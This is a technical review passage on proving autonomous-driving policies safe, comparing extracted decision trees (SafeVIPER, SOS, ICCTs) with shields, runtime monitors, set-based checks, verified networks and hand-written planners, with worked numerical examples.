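4. The new tree takes a driving test. If it violates no constraint, it joins a list of safe candidates.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program tests all the candidates again. It returns the one with the highest reward, after subtracting a large penalty for any violations.

Fraunhofer IIS mentions three safety extensions without naming them. They are probably the set of critical runs, the entry test and the penalty in the final selection, since VIPER has none of these.

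SafeVIPER keeps all the critical runs, which random sampling can miss. If only 10 of 100,000 recorded states show how a crash develops, a random sample of 5,000 states has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Keeping these states helps only if the oracle handles them correctly.

The entry test and the final selection remove trees that crash often but, like other simulated tests, can miss rare failures.

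### Reading the tree

The printed tree has 27 tests and 28 leaves. It uses only five features: the distance and relative speed of both the nearer and the farther car, and the automated car's own speed. A positive relative speed means the other car is faster, and a negative distance means it is behind.

Suppose the nearer car is 50 m ahead and 1 m/s slower, and the farther car is 58 m ahead and 3 m/s slower. Five tests lead to the decision:

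| Test | Answer |
|---|---|
| Farther car at most 60.4 m ahead? | yes |
| Farther car at most 3.6 m/s faster? | yes |
| Nearer car at most 4.2 m/s faster? | yes |
| Nearer car at most 43.5 m ahead? | no |
| Farther car at least 0.8 m behind? | no → move left |

If the farther car were behind, the tree would make the automated car accelerate instead. Plinge and colleagues explain that in this case the automated car has probably already changed lanes and has a clear road ahead. When both cars are in front, they interpret the move to the left as a signal that the automated car is about to overtake, and they expect the other drivers to cooperate.

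None of the tree's 27 tests uses a car's lane directly. Lane information can enter the tree's decisions only through the distances, and a reader has to infer it from them too. Distances may be a good guide to lanes in this scenario, where every run begins with all three cars in the right lane, but they would be unreliable in ordinary traffic.

The tree is small enough that a reader can find other questionable decisions in it. For example, if the nearer car is 10 m behind and approaching at 5 m/s, while the farther car is 30 m behind and driving at the same speed as the automated car, the tree selects braking. It checks only that the distance to the nearer car is at most 70.9 m, which is true of every car behind. If the approaching car is in the same lane, braking makes a collision more likely.

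This state may never occur in the overtaking task, and a simulated driver would normally slow down in time. An assessor would still want to know which reason makes the decision acceptable, because neither is certain to apply on a real road.

### Is the tree safer than its oracle?

Schmidt and colleagues claim that the tree is "safer than the neural network policy trained for safety". The 2024 chapter, which has three of the same four authors, claims only that the tree matches the network's performance and safety.

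The experiment was well designed for this question. The researchers trained networks with and without the safety measures, then compared each network with a tree from ordinary VIPER and one from SafeVIPER. They tested all six types of policy in the original traffic and in a harder version where the other cars randomly changed speed, and they repeated the training five times.

According to Plinge and colleagues, safety training made crashes much less frequent and lowered the score by less than 10%. The improvement was larger in the harder traffic. They show the crash rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. They also report that some repetitions had no crashes in both the original and the harder traffic, with scores of up to 1,358 in the original, which suggests that some others did have crashes.

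The researchers measured crashes over 20,000 time steps, which is 500 full-length runs. A policy that crashes in 0.6% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 500 without a crash.

An extracted tree can outperform its oracle, but this may be due to selection rather than the tree itself. SafeVIPER trains many trees, discards those that fail a test and returns the best of the rest. The best of many networks, selected in the same way, might be just as safe. A fair comparison would train equal numbers of trees and networks, then test the best of each in new runs.

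Whatever the crash rates, only the tree has a safety proof.

### What SafeVIPER's proof covers

Schmidt and colleagues used Z3 and the method described earlier to check the tree on a linearised model of the lane-change scenario. The chapter does not give the model's equations, the permitted start states, the behaviour of the other cars or the number of time steps the proof covers. A run lasts 40 steps, so a proof covering only ten, for example, might end before the car has finished overtaking.

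How the proof models the other drivers also matters, because the intelligent driver model is strongly nonlinear. One term in its formula makes a driver brake in proportion to 1/gap². Halving the gap quadruples this term, but a straight-line approximation made at the original gap predicts that it only doubles. If the proof uses this approximation, the middle car could brake much harder in the simulator than in the proof as it closes in on the slow car, leaving the automated car behind it less room than the proof assumes.

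The simulations test the tree in more realistic traffic but only on a sample of runs, while the proof covers every run of a simpler model. Neither shows that the tree is safe in every run of the more realistic traffic.

Plinge and colleagues also describe a longer pipeline in which the Driver Dojo simulator generates varied traffic, SafeDQN trains the oracle, SafeVIPER extracts the tree and a solver verifies it. However, they tested SafeDQN and SafeVIPER on different tasks and do not describe a tree extracted from a SafeDQN policy. They say the approach extends to roundabouts and junctions, but their results for trees cover only overtaking. They note that verification requires a usable mathematical description of the scenario, which is harder to write for a busy junction than for three cars on a highway.

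### Cruise control that is safe before it becomes a tree

*SOS* (2019) first computes a safe policy and then compresses it while keeping it safe, rather than extracting a tree and then checking it. The paper demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible but never closer than 5 m.

The method has three steps:

1. A program called Uppaal Tiga treats driving as a game against the car ahead. For each state, it lists actions that keep the car safe whatever the car ahead does.
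2. A second program, Uppaal Stratego, uses reinforcement learning to choose among these actions. It tries to keep the total distance to the car ahead, added up over the run, as small as possible.
3. A tree-fitting program converts the resulting table into a decision tree.

The method uses no neural network. The learning program can choose only from safe actions, so it cannot learn an unsafe policy, however poor its training.

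Tree fitting could still introduce errors, because CART normally gives each leaf its most common action. If a leaf contains ten states, and braking is safe in all ten, holding speed in eight and accelerating in one, the method used in *SOS* allows only braking. When the tree must reproduce the table exactly, the method keeps splitting until each action is safe in all of a leaf's states or in none of them.

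The table has almost 6 million entries, while the tree that reproduces it has 2,713 nodes. Engineers can convert the tree into nested if-statements and run it on a small computer in the car.

The researchers also found a way to shrink the tree while keeping it safe. Before learning, a state often has several safe actions. If one leaf allows only braking and its neighbour allows braking or holding speed, the program can merge them into a leaf that allows only braking. The learning program then looks for the best policy among the remaining actions. The car may now have to brake where it could safely have held its speed, so it follows at a greater distance.

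Merging leaves after the learning step would not work, because each state then has only one action. A leaf for braking and a leaf for accelerating have no action in common.

A tree with 2,485 nodes increased the total distance by 10%. If the total distance is allowed to double, the tree can shrink to less than half its original size. The researchers describe the increase in distance for a tree with 1,247 nodes as reasonable.

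Designing better tests shrank the tree much further. A tree of only 25 nodes was enough when the tests used quantities from the physics of driving, such as the time until the car ahead would reach its lowest speed if it kept braking. Choosing such quantities takes expert knowledge, but here it improved readability far more than pruning did.

### The assumptions behind the cruise-control proof

The guarantee has no time limit and covers the motion between decisions. To achieve this, the researchers calculate upper and lower bounds on the distance and speeds during each period, and the program treats a state as safe only if the whole range between the bounds is safe. This method also covers fractional distances and speeds, although the table contains only whole numbers.

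In the traffic model, both cars can drive forwards at up to 20 m/s and backwards at up to 10 m/s. Their acceleration is always −2, 0 or 2 m/s², and they can switch between these values instantly. The automated car can detect the other car up to 200 m ahead.

Allowing the car ahead to reverse makes the model more cautious than most, but limiting that car's braking to 2 m/s² is unrealistic, since cars can brake several times as hard in an emergency. If both cars were travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in 25 m, while a follower braking at 2 m/s² would need 100 m. Even if it reacted instantly, the follower would need a gap of at least 75 m to avoid a collision. The model excludes this case because it limits both cars to the same weak braking.

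Engineers could change the limits and compute a new policy. Adding vehicles is harder because the method must cover every combination of distances and speeds. A second car with 200 possible distances and 31 possible speeds could make the table 6,200 times as large, with about 37 billion entries. SafeVIPER avoids such a table by learning from sampled runs, but its tree has no guarantee until the solver checks it.

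### Trees trained directly for driving

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, also use no oracle. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), tested in the user study above, suit continuous actions such as steering by a certain angle.

During training, each test in the tree stores a weight for every feature. To make a decision, the program keeps only the feature with the largest weight and returns yes or no. For example, suppose two features have values 2 and 3 and weights 2 and 1, and the test has an offset of 1. The program keeps the first feature and returns yes because 2 × 2 − 1 is greater than zero. This test is equivalent to checking whether the first feature is above 0.5.

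As in SYMPOL, the program calculates the updates using a smooth version of each test. The researchers can also limit how many features the linear formulas in the leaves use.

This method avoids converting a smooth tree into an ordinary one after training, a step that can ruin a policy. In the lane-keeping task, a smooth tree's average score fell from 465 to −43,526 after conversion.

### Results on four driving tasks

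In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane. In the other three tasks, one automated car tries to keep traffic flowing smoothly among simulated human drivers. The roads in these tasks are a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring, and a figure eight, where cars cross paths in the middle.

The table shows average rewards from five training runs. The researchers fitted the first type of tree to recordings of a large network and trained the second with DAgger to copy the same kind of network. The last column shows the best of three network sizes.

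| Task | Tree from recordings | DAgger tree | ICCT, two features per formula | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | −359 | 395 | 459 | 478 |
| Ring, one lane | 123 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Ring, several lanes | 503 | 1,249 | 1,280 | 1,240 |
| Figure eight | 831 | 1,114 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

The ICCTs in this table have 16 leaves and 125 to 205 parameters, while the largest networks have about 69,000 to 83,000. The trees still perform almost as well or better.

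Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs outperformed networks by up to 33%. This figure comes from the ring with several lanes and compares the best ICCT with the average of three network sizes, one of which scored only 646. The best ICCT outperformed the best network by about 3%.

The results also support extraction. On the figure-eight road, the DAgger tree had the highest average, though its lead was small relative to the variation between training runs. On the ring with several lanes, it scored 1,249, while networks of the size it copied averaged 1,012. Those networks' results varied widely, so the tree may have copied one of the better ones. As with SafeVIPER, beating the average network doesn't show that the tree improved on its own oracle.

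Fitting a tree to recordings was much less reliable. In lane keeping, a 256-leaf tree fitted this way scored −359, while a 16-leaf tree trained with DAgger scored 395. This matches the earlier explanation that small copying errors lead to unfamiliar states.

### The robot demonstration and the missing proof

Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT on physical robots in the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Fourteen small robots drove around a figure-eight course. The tree controlled one of them, and a screen showed which tests and leaf it was using at each moment.

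The demonstration shows that the policy can run on real machines and that people can follow its decisions live. It covers only one traffic situation in a controlled laboratory, so it is not a safety test.

The researchers argue that engineers can verify ICCTs, citing research that verifies similar trees in time proportional to the size of the tree. That research concerns the robustness of single decisions, not collisions over a whole run, and the researchers do not report a safety proof for any of the driving tasks.

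A proof for the single-lane ring road would also need a model of the 21 other drivers, which would be large even if the policy's tree is small. The policy receives the position and speed of all 22 vehicles, 44 inputs in total.

The results table reports only average reward, with no separate crash rate. ICCTs are therefore good evidence that small trees can drive well in simulation, but their safety is still unproven.

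### A readable program that controls neural networks

In *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021) made only part of the policy readable. They trained separate neural networks to drive straight, turn left, turn right, change to the left lane and change to the right lane. A hand-written program decides which network is in control.

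Suppose the car has to turn right at a junction with traffic lights. The program first activates the network for driving straight, and the car slows down as it approaches. If the light is red, the program keeps the car stationary. When the light turns green, the program activates the network for turning right.

This division makes training easier because each network has a simple task and few inputs. The network for driving straight receives only four numbers: the car's speed and its distances from its target, the centre of the lane and the car ahead.

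The researchers wrote safety rules into the program as assertions, conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. They checked the program with Nagini, a tool that verifies Python code. This lets engineers prove that the program never tells the car to drive through a red light, which would be difficult to show for a single large network.

The proof covers the program and relies on simple guarantees about the networks, such as that the car will brake in time when the program orders a stop. If a network steers badly in the middle of a turn, the car can crash even if the program made every decision correctly.

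The lane-change networks receive the car's direction, speed and distance from the target, but no information about other vehicles. The program therefore has to check that there is enough room before it activates a network, and to intervene if another car moves into the gap during the manoeuvre.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator. They based some scenarios on typical pre-crash situations published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and also tested longer routes with random traffic. These tests cover the program and the networks together, which the proof does not do.

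Their approach suits rules that depend on a few clear conditions, such as traffic lights and right of way. It is less suitable for SafeVIPER's overtaking task, where the difficult part is judging distances and speeds.

### How the studies compare

| | SafeVIPER | SOS | ICCTs | Program-triggered networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | overtake two cars on a highway | follow one car | keep in lane; smooth traffic on three roads | turns, lane changes and junctions |
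| Inputs | five features in the printed tree | distance and speeds of two cars | 12 to 66 numbers | four or five numbers per network |
| Readable form | tree with 27 tests and 28 leaves | tree with 2,713 nodes, or 25 with specially designed tests | trees with 16 leaves | Python program; the manoeuvres remain neural networks |
| What was proved | no crash | distance of at least 5 m at all times | no safety proof reported | the program follows its safety rules |
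| Main assumptions | linearised motion; number of steps not stated | both cars accelerate and brake by at most 2 m/s² | – | the networks carry out their manoeuvres correctly |
| Where tested | simulation | its own traffic model | simulation and 14 small robots | CARLA simulator |

Of these four studies, only SafeVIPER trains a neural network, extracts a tree from it and proves that the tree is safe. But its published description leaves out details needed to judge or repeat the proof. *SOS* provides the clearest guarantee, though only for following one car with weak brakes. ICCTs handle up to 21 other vehicles but have no proof. The program-triggered system handles the widest range of manoeuvres but leaves the driving itself unverified.

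The two newer driving studies described in the previous section also cover only part of the procedure. Zeng and colleagues provide no safety proof, and Kresse and colleagues verify logic circuits rather than trees.

The comparison cannot show which method is best, because each study used a different task and a different definition of success. A fairer test would apply the methods to the same overtaking scenario, with published equations and the same limits on other drivers. It would report how long each proof's guarantee lasts, how often each policy crashes in a more detailed simulator, and how much of the driving unverified components handle.

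## Alternatives that do without extraction

An extracted tree may perform worse than the network it copies, as with the half-cheetah robot, and it can use only inputs that a person can name. It may still fail verification. All 21 cart-pole trees that König and colleagues extracted failed. Engineers who need a safe car but not a readable policy can keep the network and check its actions while it drives, or prove that the network itself is safe. They can also write the planner by hand and verify the program.

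### How a shield works

A shield leaves the network unchanged and blocks or replaces its unsafe actions during driving. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect it. In pre-shielding, the shield supplies a list of safe actions and the network picks one of them. In post-shielding, the network picks first, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but it can disrupt training if the algorithm credits the reward to the action the network picked instead of the one the car carried out.

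To compute a shield, a program treats driving as a game against the other drivers, as in *SOS*. It starts with the set of unsafe states, such as collisions, and adds every state from which the other drivers can force the car into the set, whatever the car does. It repeats this step until it finds no new states.

The car-following model from the section on proofs is a simple example. Each second, the gap falls by the closing speed, and braking then lowers the closing speed by 4 m/s. Suppose the car is closing at 10 m/s on a car ahead that keeps a constant speed.

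| Round | Gaps from which a collision is unavoidable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 10 m | the gap closes within a second, before braking has any effect |
| 2 | up to 16 m | after one second of braking, at most 6 m remain at a closing speed of 6 m/s |
| 3 | up to 18 m | after two seconds of braking, at most 2 m remain at a closing speed of 2 m/s |

A fourth round adds nothing, because after three seconds of braking the cars are moving apart. At a gap of 25 m, the shield therefore allows braking but blocks holding speed, which would leave only 15 m. At 30 m it allows both. If the car ahead can also brake, the program has to check each of that car's possible actions, and the limits become longer.

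The remaining states form an inductive invariant for any shielded policy, so the guarantee has no time limit. It also still holds after retraining, because the shield does not depend on how the network selects actions.

In dense traffic, there may be no action that is safe against everything other drivers could do. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the car could still keep its collision risk over a set number of steps within a limit. This limit applies to each decision separately. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action fails 10% of the time and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action every time because the car could behave safely afterwards, but a policy that takes it four times in a row fails in 34% of runs.

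Shields can handle models with billions of states, but a realistic traffic model may need far more. Engineers can reduce the number by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the car's destination.

### Monitoring the model as well as the action

A shield protects the car only if traffic behaves as the model assumes. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), therefore check this assumption during driving. They start from a controller that they verified with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It does not prescribe one action but lists all the actions that are safe in each state. Software converts the proof into two formulas, called monitors, which are quick to evaluate:

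1. The model monitor compares the last two states with the equations of motion. It checks whether the car's last action could have produced the state that the sensors now report.
2. If it could, the controller monitor removes unsafe actions from the list, and the learning algorithm chooses from the rest.
3. If it could not, the algorithm may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer proved that this method is safe as long as the model is accurate. The last step is less reckless than it may look, because the model's list of safe actions has no guarantee once the model is wrong.

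They tested the method on adaptive cruise control with a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores Q-values in a table. The results below are for policies trained for 100,000 steps, each tested from the same 12,848 start states. "Disturbed" means the gap had a 5% chance of suddenly changing by two units, which the model does not allow for.

| Policy | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
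|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary learning, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| With monitors, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But even with monitors, the car lost the vehicle ahead from 96% of the start states, so the policy was safe but not useful. This is partly due to the basic learning method.

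Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the algorithm for returning to states that fit the model. With disturbances at 50% of steps, this modestly reduced the number of start states that led to a crash, from 41 to 34. No proof guarantees this improvement.

### Set-based checks in real traffic

A shield computed in advance has to cover every traffic situation the car may meet. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers this infeasible for many driving tasks. She makes the same objection to verifying a finished policy, and names VIPER as an example. She proposes checking only the car's current situation instead.

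For highway driving, the network chooses between manoeuvres such as staying in lane and changing lane. Before each choice, the software plans a trajectory for every manoeuvre and calculates all the positions that surrounding vehicles could physically reach. It removes any manoeuvre whose trajectory overlaps these positions. If no manoeuvre remains, a fail-safe controller takes over.

Krasowski and her co-authors tested this on recorded highway traffic. They trained some networks with the check and some without, then tested each network both with and without it.

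| Training | Tested with the check | Tested without the check |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | caused no collisions; reached the goal in 87% or 75% of scenarios | collided in 23% or 27% of scenarios |
| Without the check | caused no collisions; reached the goal in 87% of scenarios | caused collisions in about 1% of scenarios |

The pairs of figures are for networks with and without memory. Networks trained with the check drove dangerously without it, because they had never experienced the situations it prevented. For the same reason, an oracle trained with such a check may give poor examples in exactly the states where an extracted tree needs good ones.

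The shielded networks drove at almost the same average speed as the recorded human drivers. They never violated the safe distance, though the human drivers sometimes did.

However, the check made the average training step about 49 times as long (5.46 seconds instead of 0.112), although the researchers report a factor of 16. They say they would have to optimise the software before using it in real vehicles. Another method in the thesis, which changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, ran in real time on a small model car.

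At urban intersections, the network chose from 63 combinations of route, acceleration and lane. In traffic recorded at three German intersections, the full check again prevented the car from causing collisions. Checking only for safe distances within lanes helped the car reach its goal more often, but did not prevent all the collisions it could cause. The full check also covered crossing traffic, but with it the car reached its goal much less often. It ignored right of way, so the car waited until nobody could possibly enter the intersection.

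### Constraints on objects in an image

The methods described so far receive exact positions and speeds, but a car has to estimate them from sensor data. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a verified monitor to a network that learns directly from images. A separate object detector finds the positions of objects that matter for safety. The monitor uses these positions to check each action and replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. The driving network still receives the whole image, so it can learn from details that the detector ignores.

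The proof assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and that each position is wrong by no more than a known distance. If the maximum error is 1 m and the detector measures a gap of 20 m, the monitor has to allow for a gap as small as 19 m.

In a simulated cruise-control task, training with the ordinary learning algorithm PPO led to 13,983 safety violations. With the monitor, there were none, and the reward rose from 529 to 967. The monitor also prevented all violations in three other tasks. In one of them, the program could earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up the debris, so a policy that maximised reward would have been unsafe.

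These results come from simple drawn scenes, for which the detector needed only one example image of each object and one background. On a real road, a detector may miss a car, which a limit on position errors does not cover. The method therefore makes the assumption about perception explicit but does not prove it.

### Proving the network itself safe

Shields leave open whether the network would be safe on its own. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), answer this question by dividing the proof into two parts. The method, which uses differential dynamic logic, the language of KeYmaera X, works as follows:

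1. Engineers prove that a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, prevents collisions for unlimited time.
2. Software turns the envelope into a formula that is true when an action is permitted.
3. A verifier searches the states in the envelope's invariant for one in which the network's action is not permitted.

If no such state exists, the network always stays within the envelope, so the safety proof also applies to the network. The verifier checks only single decisions, because the envelope's safety proof already covers the whole journey.

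In their cruise-control example, the invariant requires the gap to be at least v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed v when braking at rate B. Suppose the car is 45 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and decides once a second. It needs 40 m, so the state is in the invariant. Holding speed for the next second would leave 25 m, less than the 40 m still needed, so the envelope forbids it. Braking would leave 27.5 m and reduce the closing speed to 15 m/s, at which the car needs only 22.5 m, so the envelope permits it. The network therefore has to brake in this state to pass the check.

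Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the term v² directly. A procedure called Mosaic encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the problem into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle. If the verifier reports a violation, it may be a false alarm caused by the straight lines, so Mosaic checks the original curve with an SMT solver. The solver does not need to represent the whole network, because a network made of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, is exactly linear within a small region. Mosaic therefore reports a violation exactly when one exists.

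### What Mosaic found in cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 nodes to follow another car. Mosaic showed that the network chose an unsafe action in about 3% of the states examined, and that some of these actions led to crashes. They retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs from the unsafe regions. After two rounds, Mosaic proved in 124 seconds that the network was safe except at extremely small gaps, where an emergency braking controller could take over.

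Other tools did much worse on the same task. Z3, the solver that verified VIPER's trees, returned no result for the retrained network after 30 minutes. Four tools that follow a network's decisions over time tried to verify the original network on 0.009% of the states. Only one succeeded, taking about 12 minutes to produce a proof that covered a tenth of a second.

The verification is more impressive than the traffic model, in which the car ahead never changes speed and maximum braking and acceleration are both set to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The result shows that the method works, but it does not show that the network could follow a real car.

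In a separate test on a simulated airship, a network performed very well on average. Only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its state space, because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

### A highway proof with more realistic traffic

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same approach to a published highway case study. Its model covers a single lane with another car either ahead or behind. The other car can change its acceleration at any time within fixed limits. The automated car may react at irregular intervals, up to a maximum delay, and its brakes may not always deliver full force. No car can drive backwards. The proof of the envelope covers an unlimited length of time and holds for any values of these limits that meet a few basic conditions, so engineers can insert the values for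 a particular car without redoing the proof.

The researchers use the resulting formula in three ways. It can trigger a fallback controller when the network picks an unsafe action. It can act as a shield, so that the car takes the permitted action to which the network gives the highest probability. A verifier can also use it to check the network before the car drives.

The verifier identified all the unsafe behaviour of two networks trained in the case study's simulator, highway-env. The researchers also found that the simulator did not match the written specification. They tried to correct the differences but still found many counterexamples, which they interpret as signs of problems in the training environment. A network trained in a simulator whose rules differ from those assumed in the proof is unlikely to pass verification, and so is a tree copied from it.

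### How far network verification has come

Network verifiers have improved considerably since Bastani and colleagues compared trees and networks in 2018. Teuber and colleagues report that some can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU nodes if they only have to check small changes to a given input. Checking a network's entire range of inputs is much harder. The largest network the team verified this way had 270 nodes and advised pilots on avoiding collisions. The analysis took between 17 minutes and 5.5 hours, depending on the previous advice.

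Even SafeDQN's small networks have almost twice as many nodes as this one, and Gigaflow's is far larger. The number of inputs matters even more than the number of nodes. Mosaic's worst-case running time grows with 2 to the power of M + N + 2ᴵ, where M is the number of basic conditions in the formula, N the number of nodes and I the number of inputs. With the two inputs of the cruise-control task, 2ᴵ is 4. With the 19 inputs of the highway policy that Paleja and colleagues trained, it is over 500,000. Real running times are usually far shorter than the worst case, but these methods suit policies with few inputs.

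Control envelopes avoid reasoning about sequences of decisions, which Marzari and colleagues identified in 2026 as the main bottleneck, but they work only for tasks in which someone can find and prove an envelope. Small cruise-control networks can therefore now be verified directly, so ease of proof is a weak reason to extract a tree from them, though it remains a good reason for larger networks. Teuber and colleagues did not test a tree on the same task, so it is unclear how much faster verifying one would be today.

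### Writing the planner by hand

Engineers can also write the planner as a finite-state machine instead of training a policy. They can then verify it with a model checker, a program that explores every situation the planner and the traffic model can reach together.

Suppose a planner starts a lane change if the nearest car behind in the left lane is at least 30 m away. The change takes three seconds, and the planner does not check the gap again. If other cars can approach at up to 12 m/s, the model checker finds a run in which a car starts 30 m behind and gains 36 m before the change is complete. Engineers can then make the required gap depend on the closing speed, or let the planner abandon the lane change.

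However, the planner in a car is a program, and a model that engineers write separately may differ from it. In a study presented in 2024 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools, researchers instead derived the model from the C++ code of a behaviour planner. If engineers change the code, they can derive the model again instead of updating it by hand. The proof still depends on whether the derived model represents the code correctly and whether the traffic model is realistic.

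A hand-written planner needs no training or extraction, and engineers know why each rule is there. But they have to think of the rules themselves. They can use verification to show that a rule is unsafe, but not to find a better way to merge into dense traffic.

### The case for keeping extraction

The table compares the alternatives with an extracted tree.

| Method | What has a guarantee | What people can read | Extra computation while driving | Model required |
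|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield or monitor prepared in advance | every action the car carries out | the safety rule, but not the network | little: looking up an entry or evaluating a formula | all traffic situations the car may meet |
| Set-based check | every action the car carries out | why a manoeuvre was blocked | a lot: predictions and trajectories for each decision | movement limits for the vehicles nearby |
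| Verified network | the network's own actions | the control envelope, but not the network | none | a proved envelope, usually with few inputs |
| Hand-written planner | the planner's actions | the whole program | none | traffic and the planner's code |
| Extracted tree | the tree's actions | the whole tree, if it is small | none | all traffic situations the specification covers |

The main argument for extraction is that people and solvers can inspect the whole policy that runs in the car. A shield, even one explained by trees, does not show why the network prefers one safe action to another. A tree can also reveal odd but safe behaviour, such as needless lane changes. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows.

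Supporters can also point out that a tree needs only one proof, before the car drives, and no checks on the road. This is a strong argument against set-based checks, which must finish within a fraction of a second at every decision. It is weaker against monitors and verified networks, because their control envelope also needs only one proof. The envelope remains valid after retraining, whereas a newly extracted tree needs a new proof.

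The best choice depends mainly on how many other vehicles matter and how clear the rules are:

- For following one car in a lane, a control envelope already exists, so a monitored or directly verified network is a good choice. A tree makes sense if an assessor has to read the policy.
- For a limited manoeuvre with a few measurable features, such as SafeVIPER's overtaking task, extraction is at its most useful. The best distances and speeds are hard to write down by hand, but the tree can remain small.
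- For lane changes in dense traffic, set-based checks are more practical, because they consider only the vehicles that are actually nearby.
- For traffic lights and right of way, hand-written rules are better, since the law already states most of the conditions. Krasowski's results at intersections show how much a car loses without them.
- For networks that drive from camera images, a tree has no meaningful features to test. A monitor that uses detected objects is the most realistic of these options.

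### Combining a verified tree with a shield

Engineers can combine methods. For example, they can let the network drive and use a verified tree as the fallback, much like the synthesised programs described earlier. A shield allows the network's action only if the next state stays within the tree's inductive invariant.

The small tree from the section on proofs brakes if the gap is at most 40 m and closing. For closing speeds r up to 10 m/s, its invariant requires a gap of at least 5 + 2.5·r metres. Suppose the gap is 35 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the network's action is to hold speed. After one second the gap would be 25 m, but the invariant would require 30 m. The shield therefore switches to the tree, which brakes. The gap still shrinks to 25 m after one second, but the closing speed drops to 6 m/s, for which the invariant requires only 20 m.

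The shield computed at the start of this section would have allowed the network to hold speed, because braking from 25 m still prevents a collision. The invariant is stricter because it guarantees safety under this tree. This reduces performance somewhat, but the car always has a simple, readable policy to fall back on.

The tree can also drive by itself while a monitor checks the assumptions behind its proof. If the proof assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the monitor compares the measured braking with this limit. When the car ahead brakes harder, the proof no longer applies, and a set-based check or an emergency controller can take over. A violation points to an error in the model or the measurements. Engineers can record violations and use them to correct the environment model before the next proof.

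## From a proved policy to a dependable vehicle

A company could skip the proof and drive its cars until their record shows that they are safe. This works for minor crashes, but fatal crashes are so rare that gathering enough evidence before release would take far too long.

### How far a car must drive without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated the necessary distance. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation asks how long a test must be so that a car with this death rate would be unlikely to pass it by luck:

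1. The chance F of a death in any one mile is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of a mile without a death is 1 − F.
2. The chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F), or about 3/F, which is 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to complete the test. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because it would have to drive until about 96 people had died. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

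Fleets have grown since 2016. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, robotaxi companies in China and the United States had 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove as much as Kalra and Paddock assumed, together they would cover 275 million miles in about two months. But the vehicles belong to different companies, and each new version of the software is, strictly speaking, a new driver with no driving record. These miles also come too late to inform the decision to release the cars, because the public is already exposed to the risk while they are driven.

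*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates of billions of miles on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, since the formula above does not use the bell curve.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a more basic objection. Nobody tests a car on public roads without good reasons to think it is safe, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to those reasons. In an invented example, a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. If both are equally likely before testing, it takes 99 million miles without a death to reduce the chance that the car is bad to 1.2%. If earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car is good, it takes only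 50 million.

A proof can be part of this earlier evidence, and engineers can repeat it for each new version of the software. But it cannot justify 90% confidence in a whole car, because it covers only the planner.

### Where the real car departs from the model

The small tree from the section on proofs brakes when the gap is at most 40 m and closing. If the closing speed is at most 10 m/s and the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the gap always stays above 12 m. The table shows how much of this margin is left when reality differs from the model.

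| Difference from the model | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| None | more than 12 m |
| The sensors report the gap as 10 m too long | more than 2 m |
| Braking starts one second late | more than 2 m |
| Braking lowers the closing speed by 2 m/s each second instead of 4 | just above 0 m |
| The sensors report the gap as 10 m too long and braking starts one second late | a collision is possible |

A sensor error and a delay can together cause the car to crash even though neither does alone, so testing one fault at a time would miss this.

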